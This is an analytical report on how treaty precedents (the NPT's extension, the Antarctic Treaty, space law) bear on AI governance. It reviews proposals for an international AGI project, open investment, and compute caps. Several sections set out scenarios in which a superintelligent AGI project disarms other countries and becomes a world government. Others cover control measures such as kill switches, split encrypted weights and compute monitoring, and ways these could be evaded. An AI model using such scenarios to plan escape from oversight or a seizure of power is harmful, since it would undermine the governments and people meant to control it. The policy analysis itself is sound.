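Defenders of the extension point out that the treaty has worked. President Kennedy feared that some twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s. Nine have them today, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) observed that more countries had abandoned nuclear weapons programmes than had begun them since the treaty came into force. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and South Africa gave up actual weapons. Because the treaty is permanent, its members also avoid repeated fights over whether it should exist. SWP (2026), a German research institute, argues that the NPT remains resilient even after three failed reviews.

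Much of this evidence, however, is about the treaty itself rather than its permanence. All four countries that gave up weapons joined before the 1995 decision, while the NPT still had an expiry date. Craig and colleagues attribute the wave of new members in the early 1990s largely to American pressure, which would also have existed under a 25-year renewal. A renewal conference in 2020 might have been dangerous because it would have fallen between two failed reviews. But a review needs consensus, so one or two angry governments can make it fail, whereas renewal needed only a majority.

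Judging by the timing, I think the nuclear powers' actions as a decision approached are stronger evidence than their later failures to act that the weaker side gave up its leverage for too little.

The security declarations and the concession on the test ban came shortly before the conference, and the test-ban treaty came the year after. Modest pressure seems to have had some effect while it lasted. A second deadline would probably have produced more such concessions, though not disarmament.

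### Privileges in an AI agreement

An AI agreement could create a similar division if it let the leading states keep their most capable systems for an interim period while everyone else abstained. Finke considers a fixed term that ends with a vote on extension, much like the NPT's, and counts good precedent among its advantages. The NPT is a good precedent for keeping an agreement in force but a poor one for ending a privilege, because the only time governments used this procedure on the nuclear powers' position, they made the treaty that supported it permanent.

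Privileges can take milder forms. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, borrows partly from the NPT but would forbid every country to build superintelligence. It would reserve five of the fifteen seats on its executive council for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. Each would have one vote and no veto, so the other ten members could outvote them.

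The NPT's drafters made an avoidable mistake by putting the nuclear states' right to keep their weapons and the ban on other states acquiring them under a single expiry date. Non-nuclear states could not threaten that right without endangering the ban. If an AI agreement lets leading states keep something that others renounce, it could separate the two. The restrictions on dangerous development would continue by default, while the leading states' exemptions would lapse on a set date unless a majority of the other members renewed them. Those members could then refuse renewal without putting themselves at risk. The duties attached to the exemptions would also need deadlines and measurable targets, which Article VI of the NPT lacks.

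The leading states might not sign such an agreement, and the best time to ask them is before their lead grows. Even if they did sign, an AI system could keep running after the legal exemption lapsed, just as nuclear-armed states have kept warheads despite Article VI.

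## How the Antarctic Treaty suspended territorial claims

In 1959 twelve governments that disagreed about who owned Antarctica agreed to set the question aside. Unlike Intelsat's founding agreements and the NPT, their treaty set no date for returning to it. The treaty is still in force, and nobody has mined the continent or fought a war over it. This makes the treaty the obvious precedent for freezing claims to things that advanced AI could make valuable, above all the resources of space.

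### Seven claims and two reservations

Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claim parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap on the peninsula that points towards South America. According to the US National Academies, the treaty's other five founders (Belgium, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States) made no claims and recognised none. But the Soviet Union and the United States kept what Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* calls a "basis of claim", meaning they might make a claim later.

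Since 1924, the United States had held that discovering land gave a country title to it only if settlement followed. By that standard, every occupied hut was evidence for a claim, and in the late 1940s the rivals raced to build bases. In December 1947 Argentina set one up on Deception Island, where Britain already had one. Two months later Chile's president sailed to the Antarctic Peninsula and denounced British imperialism. Britain offered to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but Argentina and Chile refused. In February 1952 Argentine troops fired warning shots at a British party at Hope Bay, and Britain landed marines three days later, according to the encyclopedia article *Antarctic Treaty System*.

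The United States first tried for a permanent solution. In 1948 it proposed a United Nations trusteeship, and then a plan for eight countries to pool their sovereignty. Only Britain and New Zealand supported the second plan. Argentina and Chile regarded their sectors as national territory and saw pooling sovereignty as surrendering it. Julio Escudero, a Chilean lawyer, suggested a renewable five-year arrangement under which scientific work in Antarctica would not affect anyone's claim. State Department officials objected that this would only prolong the problem. By late 1949 their own plans had failed, and they told Chile that Escudero's was the best available.

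Britain, Argentina and Chile meanwhile made a smaller arrangement. They told one another that they saw no need to send warships south of 60°S during the 1948–49 season, apart from routine movements. That exception was a large loophole, but they repeated the statement every year until the treaty took effect in 1961.

The United States nearly made a territorial claim itself. A policy paper in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957* favoured a claim on balance, and records that Australia, New Zealand and Britain wanted the United States to take the unclaimed sector. Moore (2009), in *A 'sort' of self-denial*, argues that by choosing the treaty the United States gave up what many of its officials thought was the more important goal. But a claim would have invited a Soviet one, and the Soviet Union already had bases in the Australian sector.

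The United States and the Soviet Union wanted much the same thing on territorial claims. Over lunch at the Soviet embassy in May 1959, the Soviet ambassador seemed struck by the similarity, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959). Within days, the two countries disagreed only about who else could join the treaty and how to settle disputes.

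### Article IV, clause by clause

*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) applies to everything south of 60° South, except that it leaves countries' rights on the high seas alone. Article IV has five working parts:

1. A country that signs does not renounce any claim it has already made. This protected the seven claimants.
2. It does not renounce or weaken any basis it may have for a claim, including the past activities of its citizens. This protected the United States and the Soviet Union.
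3. It remains free to recognise or reject other countries' claims. Japan could go on recognising none, and Argentina could go on rejecting Britain's.
4. Nothing that anyone does while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, or create sovereignty.
5. No country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force.

The first three parts let every government tell its citizens that it had given up nothing. The fourth made the freeze stable by removing the legal reason for the race. Before the treaty, a government that ignored a rival's base in its sector risked appearing to consent to it. Under the treaty, it could leave the base alone because building it gave the rival no title.

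If the treaty ended, the ban on new claims would end with it. The wording of the fourth part suggests that activity during the treaty years would still not count as evidence. But a country that had run the only airfield in a region for decades would keep a practical advantage, whatever the legal status of its claim.

### Inspection and votes

The parties also needed assurance that nobody would use the freeze as cover for a military build-up. Article I bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though armed forces may support research. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Fear of the Soviet Union motivated much of this. Beck, a historian, quotes a *New York Times* article from October 1959 that warned against letting the Russians turn the region into "a kind of Antarctic Albania".

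The treaty allows unusually intrusive inspections. Any country with a vote may send its own nationals to inspect any station, ship or aircraft on the continent at any time, and may fly over any area. Members must also give advance notice of their expeditions. The N.Z. Press Association's *Full Agreement on Antarctic* described the arrangement as the world's first international inspection system.

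The twelve founders are permanent "consultative parties", which decide policy together. A country that joined later has this status, and a vote, only while it does substantial research in Antarctica. Walters (2026), in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, counts 29 members with consultative status and 29 without. Bases therefore still bring influence, but through a vote on common rules. Every decision needs the agreement of all the consultative parties at the meeting.

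### No second stage

The Antarctic Treaty suspends territorial claims only while it is in force, and Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported from the treaty conference that governments were about to sign "a temporary freeze". But the treaty dropped Escudero's five-year term and has no expiry date, and it does not require anyone to negotiate about ownership. Its preamble also looks forward to peaceful use forever, which fits the N.Z. Press Association's report that governments had preserved the continent for peaceful research "for all time".

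Members can amend the treaty at any time if all the consultative parties agree. Since 1991 any consultative party has also been able to call a review conference, though none has. A conference can approve changes by majority, but every consultative party must still ratify them. If a change has not taken effect within two years, any member may give two years' notice of withdrawal. A dissatisfied country would therefore have to win a majority for a change, see it blocked, and wait about four years before leaving.

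The treaty also provides no neutral arbiter, since a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to it consents. Unlike South Africa's negotiators, the Antarctic parties had no agreed principles for a court to apply, only the rival legal theories that the treaty was meant to set aside.

### The minerals convention and the mining ban

The treaty did not mention minerals. Its parties later spent years negotiating rules for mining, and in June 1988 they adopted a convention in Wellington that would have allowed it under controls. In May 1989 Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced that Australia would not sign. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* notes that he did so against the advice of officials and under political pressure at home. The CUHK Museum of Climate Change's *Environmental Protocol* adds that two oil spills, from the *Bahía Paraíso* off the Antarctic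 Peninsula and the *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska, had turned public opinion against mining. France joined Australia in August, and the convention never came into force.

According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, the parties negotiated a replacement in just under a year once they had changed direction. They adopted it in October 1991, although ratification took until January 1998. Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The parties also barred any tribunal from using the protocol to rule on the claims that Article IV had suspended.

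The ban does not expire in 2048, though people often assume that it does. From that year, any consultative party can call a conference to review the protocol, and the conference can propose lifting the ban under these conditions:

- The proposal must include a binding legal regime for mining that safeguards every position protected by Article IV.
- A majority of members must adopt it, including three-quarters of the countries that were consultative parties in 1991.
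- Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must ratify it, including every one of the 1991 group.

If ratification fails for three years, any member may leave on two years' notice. This is the weak point, because a country that wanted to mine could leave once a majority had sided with it. Without that majority, the ban continues. In 2023 all the consultative parties reaffirmed that the ban "does not expire in 2048 or any other year", as the US embassy told Daily Maverick (2024).

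The treaty did not address minerals, and the one attempt to add detailed rules permitting mining therefore ended in a stricter prohibition. This was probably a success, as environmentalists would say. But it also suggests that a freeze can become stricter for reasons its founders never considered, and that a single government can block a carefully negotiated second stage.

### Why the freeze held, and what strains it

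John Heap, a British official whom Beck quotes, thought the parties had little to gain from ending the arrangement and much to lose. Article IV was well drafted, but the governments that signed it also gave up nothing they could have sold, since mining under deep ice, far from any port, has never been commercially attractive. Access was so expensive that no country could have occupied much of the continent in a season or two. Stations and ships were also easy to see, so a rival would have had years to react.

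Fishing is a better test because it makes money. A sister body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), manages it by consensus. In 2026 the commission failed for the tenth year running to create a new marine protected area (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). Members also left without revised fishing rules, while pressure to expand the harvest grew (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). The existing system has survived, but its members cannot agree to strengthen it where fishing is profitable.

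The treaty's own meetings also struggle to reach agreement. At Hiroshima in May 2026, China and Russia blocked special protection for emperor penguins, which an overwhelming majority supported, and members could not agree on giving Canada, Belarus and Turkey votes, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. Almost 120,000 tourists visited Antarctica in 2024–25, and The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026) quotes a campaigner complaining that the rules for them are still largely voluntary.

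The exemption for science threatens the mining ban more directly. Protesters met the *Karpinsky*, a Russian ship that carries out seismic surveys, when it reached Cape Town in January 2023. The same survey can serve geology or oil prospecting, and an inspector who boards the ship cannot tell from the equipment which purpose it serves.

### Claims to the resources of space

The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that a country or company with a temporary lead in AI could use that lead to take unclaimed resources in the solar system, and then outgrow everyone else without using force. Almost all the resources people could ever use are around other stars, and the way they are first divided might last for a very long time.

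MacAskill suggests restrictions ranging from a ban on owning certain types or quantities of space resources to a requirement for multilateral approval before anyone uses them. The restrictions could be temporary. They could also take effect only if an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. For other star systems, he proposes a clause that would make travel or ownership depend on international agreement, or allow only journeys verified as scientific. Governments might accept such a clause without much argument because the situation seems so remote to them. MacAskill calls these ideas unvetted and expects many items on his wider list to prove misguided.

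The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of space by claiming, occupying or using it. No country had claimed the Moon, so the treaty could prohibit claims outright and did not need a provision like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which suspended existing claims. The treaty does not make clear whether a company may own the ore it digs up. A US law of 2015 allows American companies to do so.

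The Moon Agreement of 1979 is the closest thing in space law to a two-stage settlement. Nobody may own the Moon's resources while they are in the ground, and members promise to set up an international regime for extracting them, and sharing the benefits equitably, when extraction "is about to become feasible". Fewer than twenty countries belong to the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. The promise of a second stage had attracted weaker countries to Intelsat, but in the Moon Agreement it gave the countries most able to reach the Moon a reason to stay out. They would have had to negotiate over their advantage just as it became valuable.

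The Artemis Accords, a non-binding agreement that the United States launched in 2020, let early activity shape later practice, which the fourth part of Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty was designed to prevent. The Accords do not allow territorial claims, but signatories accept that extracting resources does not in itself amount to appropriation, and that an operator may declare a temporary safety zone around its site. Dozens of countries have signed, though not China or Russia.

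### Whether a freeze would survive a profitable resource

A sceptic could argue that Antarctica shows only that countries will leave alone what they do not want. The record does not rule this out, because nobody has ever been able to take anything valuable from Antarctica quickly, and the krill dispute, if anything, supports the sceptic's view.

The Antarctic procedures would also be too slow. A country that wanted to leave the treaty lawfully would need about four years, during which its neighbours could prepare. An AI-driven industry that doubled in size every year would grow sixteenfold in that time. MacAskill replies that industrial growth is visible and takes longer than improvements in software, so rivals could watch each other's construction and retaliate in kind against any breach. Cooperation is easier to sustain when the same parties meet repeatedly, as long as the injured side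 can still retaliate in the next round. But a party whose lead compounds may become too strong to retaliate against after a single breach.

In Antarctica the main prize was legal title, so suspending title removed most of the incentive to compete. In space the advantage would come from using the energy and materials. A company that ran a vast solar array would have the energy whether or not anyone recognised its claim. A freeze on claims modelled on Article IV would therefore not address the main danger. The Antarctic mining ban is a better model because it prohibits the activity. A ban could still allow small-scale and scientific uses below a fixed limit, measured in tonnes or watts so that inspectors would not have to judge anyone's purpose.

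Another difficulty with conditional restrictions is that someone must decide when the condition has been met. The leading country would have the most to lose from an announcement that an intelligence explosion had begun, and would probably have the best information about it. A threshold based on the size of the space economy is easier to measure but needs a careful definition, since satellite navigation and broadcasting are already large industries that use no resources from celestial bodies. It might also come too late if growth were fast. A ban that applied from the start and loosened by agreement would avoid both problems, but governments would have to accept it now.

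Countries would give up little by agreeing now, for the same reason that they gave up little in Antarctica in 1959. Verification is also easiest now, because everything that goes into space must leave Earth on a rocket that other countries can see. Once machines in space could build more machines from local materials, inspectors at launch sites could no longer control how much anyone took.

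## Draft terms for an interim international AGI project

William MacAskill drafted a plain-English treaty for building AGI jointly, with founding members, voting shares and a date for replacing the arrangement. Most plans for a joint project stop at a broad outline. The draft is an appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He modelled the project on Intelsat and calls it "Intelsat for AGI". He presents the note as work in progress from a line of research he does not plan to continue, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He included them anyway because some event might suddenly make governments want a joint project, and they would then need a detailed plan quickly.

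### The case for copying Intelsat

People looking for a precedent usually choose the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. In their 2025 history of Intelsat for Forethought, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the satellite business is a useful third model because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. Intelsat's members expected a return on their money and also cared about the technology for strategic reasons.

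The United States chose partners although it could have managed without them. COMSAT raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share sale and had ordered the first satellite before any other country signed. MacAskill and Hadshar take this as evidence that a leading country can gain more from a joint project than from acting alone. Governments also reached the interim agreement within two years of the American law of 1962, partly because they left some disagreements for the second stage. If AGI is only a few years away, governments would need to agree on a joint project about as quickly.

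MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that a joint AGI project is the right approach, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the others. Besides AGI's military importance and American dependence on allied chipmakers, they note that governments ran much of the early satellite research, whereas private companies lead in AI and own almost all the chips. The benefits of AGI could also be far larger than those of satellites. They suggest this might make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth an enormous amount. But it also increases what the strongest member could gain by breaking the agreement and keeping everything.

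### Members, outsiders and the training limit

MacAskill would start with nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to improve the chance China will join. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization. China could join later, but not as a founder, because he assumes the United States would refuse to include it at the start. He admits this group is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI.

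The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants a lead big enough for the project to slow down, or stop for a few months, at dangerous moments. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner.

The lead would not last if members trained equally powerful systems elsewhere. In his summary of the proposal, members ban all frontier training outside the project. But the draft treaty would let a member train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the threshold over time. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the frontier at 10^26 FLOP.

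MacAskill defends the milder rule in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He argues that the risk of an intelligence explosion comes from automated AI research, and that a blanket ban would also stop AI that helps people forecast events, analyse policy or negotiate. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies could afford such large training runs. The project could audit each model during training and place its own supervisors inside the company. Governments already punish financial fraud without precisely defining every form it takes, and he expects the same approach to work here.

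One reader replied that it would be hard to draw a clear line around AI that can do AI research. The comparison with fraud does not fully answer this, because a court can judge a fraud afterwards and order compensation, but a dangerous model already exists by the time inspectors conclude that it has crossed the line. MacAskill also acknowledges that outsiders might retrain a permitted model into a prohibited one.

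Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they kept to the training limit and did not attack members. They would receive cheap, restricted access to the project's models, some of its equity, a fair share of newly valuable resources and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would refuse AI-related trade with everyone else. According to *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), countries without frontier AI must already choose between depending on American or Chinese systems and becoming weaker by avoiding them. Good standing would give them better terms, but they would still be dependent because the project would decide by vote who qualified.

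### How the votes add up

Votes in the project would be allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that builds AGI, constraining the document that sets out how the AI should behave, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and amending or enforcing the treaty.

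The other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would get 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be sold in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points for a major decision, slightly more than the 12.5 it needed at Intelsat. The other founders would together have barely enough votes to make up the difference. If their shares were equal and one of them refused, the United States would need votes from shareholders outside the founding group.

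However, companies and individuals would get no votes with their equity, and the draft does not specify whether their shares would still count towards the total. The answer could decide whether the United States needs anyone's support:

| Share of votes (per cent) | All equity votes | Companies buy all 23 points, and only voting equity counts | Same, and countries in good standing have no votes |
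|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52.0 | 67.5 | 77.6 |
| Other founders | 15.0 | 19.5 | 22.4 |
| Countries in good standing | 10.0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Buyers of the remaining equity | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle case the United States has 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and can take every major decision alone. If unsold shares did not count, it would have the same share on the first day, before anyone had bought the remaining 23 points of equity. Its share would fall below two-thirds if other countries bought slightly more than one of those points.

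The case in the last column is possible because MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, not of good standing, and gives board seats only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If countries in good standing had no votes, other countries would have to buy more than 11 points to bring the United States below two-thirds.

MacAskill's summary avoids this problem by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to consent to a major decision, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight. But the voting clause of the draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. This is probably an oversight, since he clearly wants to constrain the United States on the most important questions. Still, if governments adopted the text as written, a country with 67.5 per cent of the votes could amend any part of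 the treaty, including the promise of a second stage.

### The promise of definitive arrangements

That promise appears in two sentences near the start of the draft treaty. The treaty creates an interim arrangement, and members must make definitive arrangements "not more than five years after the development of AGI or in 2045", whichever is earlier.

An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. By MacAskill's standard, AGI must be able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. His list of major decisions does not include appointing the committee, so the United States could apparently choose its members alone and thereby influence when the five years began.

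The draft sets no default if members fail to agree by the deadline. Intelsat's interim terms continued until new ones replaced them, and South Africa's negotiators planned a series of further steps, but MacAskill's draft includes neither provision. It also leaves open who would call the negotiations, who could take part, how participants would vote and what they could not change. The project would probably continue after a deadlock, because its staff, data centres and models would still be there. That would suit the United States, which would go on making ordinary decisions alone.

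MacAskill was only sketching a plan, so gaps are unsurprising. His priorities may also explain them. He lists five aims for an international project, roughly from most to least important, with political feasibility first and avoiding the lock-in of major decisions last.

### How an AGI project could become a world government

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that interim terms are more attractive if the project's board might end up governing the world. Their scenario assumes that developers can make AGI reliably follow the instructions they choose. With superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. In that case, other governments would regain power only if the board chose to return it.

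A private company developing AGI is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could monitor it and take it over. A coalition of governments is harder to stop, because it could control the entire chip supply chain and fewer outside countries would be strong enough to threaten it. Bringing more governments into the project therefore makes a world government somewhat more likely, while reducing the risk that a dictator would run it.

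MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate that second effect with a simple model in which the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If the leaders of four countries had to cooperate to do so, the chance that all four would want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

In this model, the risk depends on how many countries would have to cooperate rather than how many belong to the project. Under MacAskill's draft, the United States can make ordinary decisions alone, so the risk stays at 20 per cent wherever an ordinary decision would be enough. This is also why the founders' consent rule matters. The model also treats the leaders as independent of each other. One commenter on the note objected that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with opponents at home, so a single political movement could win power in several member countries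 at once.

Interim terms would let people design a world government later, with AGI's help. This second stage would be most valuable if the project became overwhelmingly powerful, but no outside country could then make the project renegotiate. If progress were slow enough for other countries to keep up, they could insist on new terms, but the founding terms would have mattered much less in that case.

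MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the proposal, he explains that he now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe.

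### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill proposes to address the enforcement problem by giving the other founders physical control over parts of the project. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. In case the United States tried to seize the data centres after creating AGI, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches inside them.

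MacAskill does not specify whether one country could shut down the project alone. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a way to require several countries to act together. Each country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message, and the data centres run only while they receive enough messages. With nine founders and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the project. MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject kill switches altogether. As a milder alternative, he suggests that each founder could own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

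The founders would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founding members. MacAskill suggests a standard method called Shamir's secret sharing, which the founders could use to divide the key that unlocks the weights. The method hides a secret number as the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and gives each participant one other point on the curve. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so a more complicated curve can require six. Five participants who combined their points would then learn nothing about the secret number.

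These devices would protect a stored model better than a running one. Computers have to unlock the weights to run the model, and half of the computers would be on American soil. A government that controlled the buildings could try to copy the unlocked model, or disconnect the kill switch before anyone used it. The other founders might also hesitate to destroy a model so valuable to them. Still, the devices would make a seizure riskier, which a written promise could not do. MacAskill includes both devices in his summary, but the text of the draft treaty has only the rule about where to put the computing power.

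### Concentrated power and stolen models

Critics of a single project worry most about concentrated power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes a version of this argument and tentatively concludes that merging western AGI development would probably do more harm than good. Competing companies sell their best systems because they need customers, and they have the expertise and the incentive to expose each other's misconduct. A merged project would not face these pressures and would work more closely with the US government. It could adopt rules to compensate, but it could also drop them once it was powerful enough. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises a similar concern about international limits on AI, many of which would also tend to centralise development.

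International membership is a partial answer, because other governments would have a motive and some means to object. It is a better answer to people who fear a purely American government project than to those who would prefer several regulated companies. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill likewise defends the multilateral project mainly as a safer alternative to a US-only one, not necessarily as the ideal path.

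Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of allies that would centralise more gradually. It would run a pilot project, increase investment based on the results, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. This would let the allies test whether their controls worked before they gave up the alternatives.

It is less clear how a single project would affect theft. The project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. But rivals would have a stronger motive to attack it and might do so earlier. If it were large enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to secure than several small projects. Each additional member country also creates opportunities for spies. Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data, which an AGI project could not safely do. Security is a reason to keep the membership small, even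 though that makes the project less legitimate.

### Bostrom's alternative of open investment

Bostrom would rather build on what already exists. In his "open global investment" model, one or more private companies develop AGI under government regulation, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide buy their shares. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, and countries that accepted rules on responsible AI could have privileged access to the shares with more votes. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force out foreign owners. Both the companies and the host government would be able to stop a dangerous system.

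He thinks that this would be faster than a treaty and would not need much government money. It would also include more people than a nationalised American project. He estimates that global share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. This comparison does not include MacAskill's proposal, which gives other countries equity.

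Bostrom also argues that American law protects property better than it protects international agreements. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would continue to cooperate fully on atomic energy after the war unless both decided to stop. In 1946, Congress cut off America's allies from the technology they had helped develop. Congress can also override a treaty with a later law, leaving other countries without a remedy in American courts. By contrast, the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation if it takes a foreign shareholder's property.

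The wartime example is a serious warning for Intelsat for AGI, which could end in much the same way. But foreign governments would want shares partly for a say in how a company used superintelligence, and compensation from a court would not restore that. Bostrom concedes that the United States has frozen or seized foreign assets during security crises, and suggests combining property rights with treaties and shared control of data centres. He also acknowledges that other countries might prefer an Intelsat arrangement because most of the tax on an American company's profits would go to the United States.

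Some readers objected to who would benefit. One, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, argued that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and investors who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that they had invested under the existing rules, which was a reason not to confiscate their gains afterwards. He added that governments could tax very large fortunes more heavily.

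Bostrom intends his model only for the period before full superintelligence. Like MacAskill, he expects people to design better institutions later, once they can see what the situation requires and have superintelligent advisers, but he sets no date for this. He is less willing than MacAskill to leave ownership undecided. Shares do not expire, and investors would buy them only if they trusted that nobody would later renegotiate what they owned. In the first stage, open global investment would therefore settle much of how AI's profits are divided, largely according to who had money to invest. MacAskill's draft does not promise to protect equity in the second stage, although his investors would probably demand the same assurance that Intelsat's investors received.

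## Draft agreements to halt or cap AI development, and how they would end

MacAskill and Bostrom both propose ways to build AGI. Other writers have drafted agreements that would stop or slow its development worldwide until people know how to do it safely. These limits are usually meant to be temporary, so someone must eventually decide whether to lift them. The drafts describe the limits in great detail but are much vaguer about that decision.

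### A compute cap from 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) was one of the first complete drafts. Members would ban the development, possession and use of any AI system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Members would review the thresholds at least once a year, and Miotti expected the thresholds to fall as developers learned to do more with less computation. The treaty would take effect once two countries had ratified it.

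The members would also promise to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency. The agency would do its own research on powerful AI and could lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely, so it would be judging its own work. If the members never created the agency, they would still hold their yearly conference, but no body would be responsible for lifting the cap. Another article bans human-level AI outright. The clause on lifting the cap does not mention that ban, so the treaty, read literally, would keep human-level AI illegal even after the agency had declared it safe.

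### The MIRI agreement of November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its Technical Governance Team wrote a much fuller draft, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a halt that could last for decades. It would give researchers time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend for it. The training rules are:

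- Nobody needs approval for a training run of less than 10^22 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an official list.
- Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Companies may keep running models that already exist, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

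Developers have already trained many models with more computation than the cap allows. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, they had trained about 30 with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Miotti's treaty would have made it illegal to possess these models.

The hardware rules apply to any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a small group could not easily train a prohibited system in secret. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, too fast for occasional inspections to catch. Members would therefore have to keep all clusters above this threshold in declared facilities under continuous monitoring.

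Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also require slow cables between the chips, which let a data centre run an existing model but make it very hard to train a new one. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off. Members would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones.

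The timetable needs work because the text gives members 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

Better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so the agreement also restricts research. The restrictions cover more efficient training of general-purpose systems, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this practical.

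### Who would run and enforce it

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to cover every country, but the Executive Council that runs it would at first consist of the United States and China. The council would act only unanimously and could amend the agreement without the consent of the agreement's other members.

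MIRI suggests that the council could act as a neutral arbitrator in disputes. That might work between two smaller members. But the council needs both American and Chinese votes, so it could never rule against either country, and a dispute between those two would be the most dangerous kind.

Enforcement starts with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities being used to develop superintelligence, whether or not the country concerned had signed. Other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues state this openly because they think clear threats deter better. The threat might be credible against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would risk nuclear war, and each might doubt that the other would do it.

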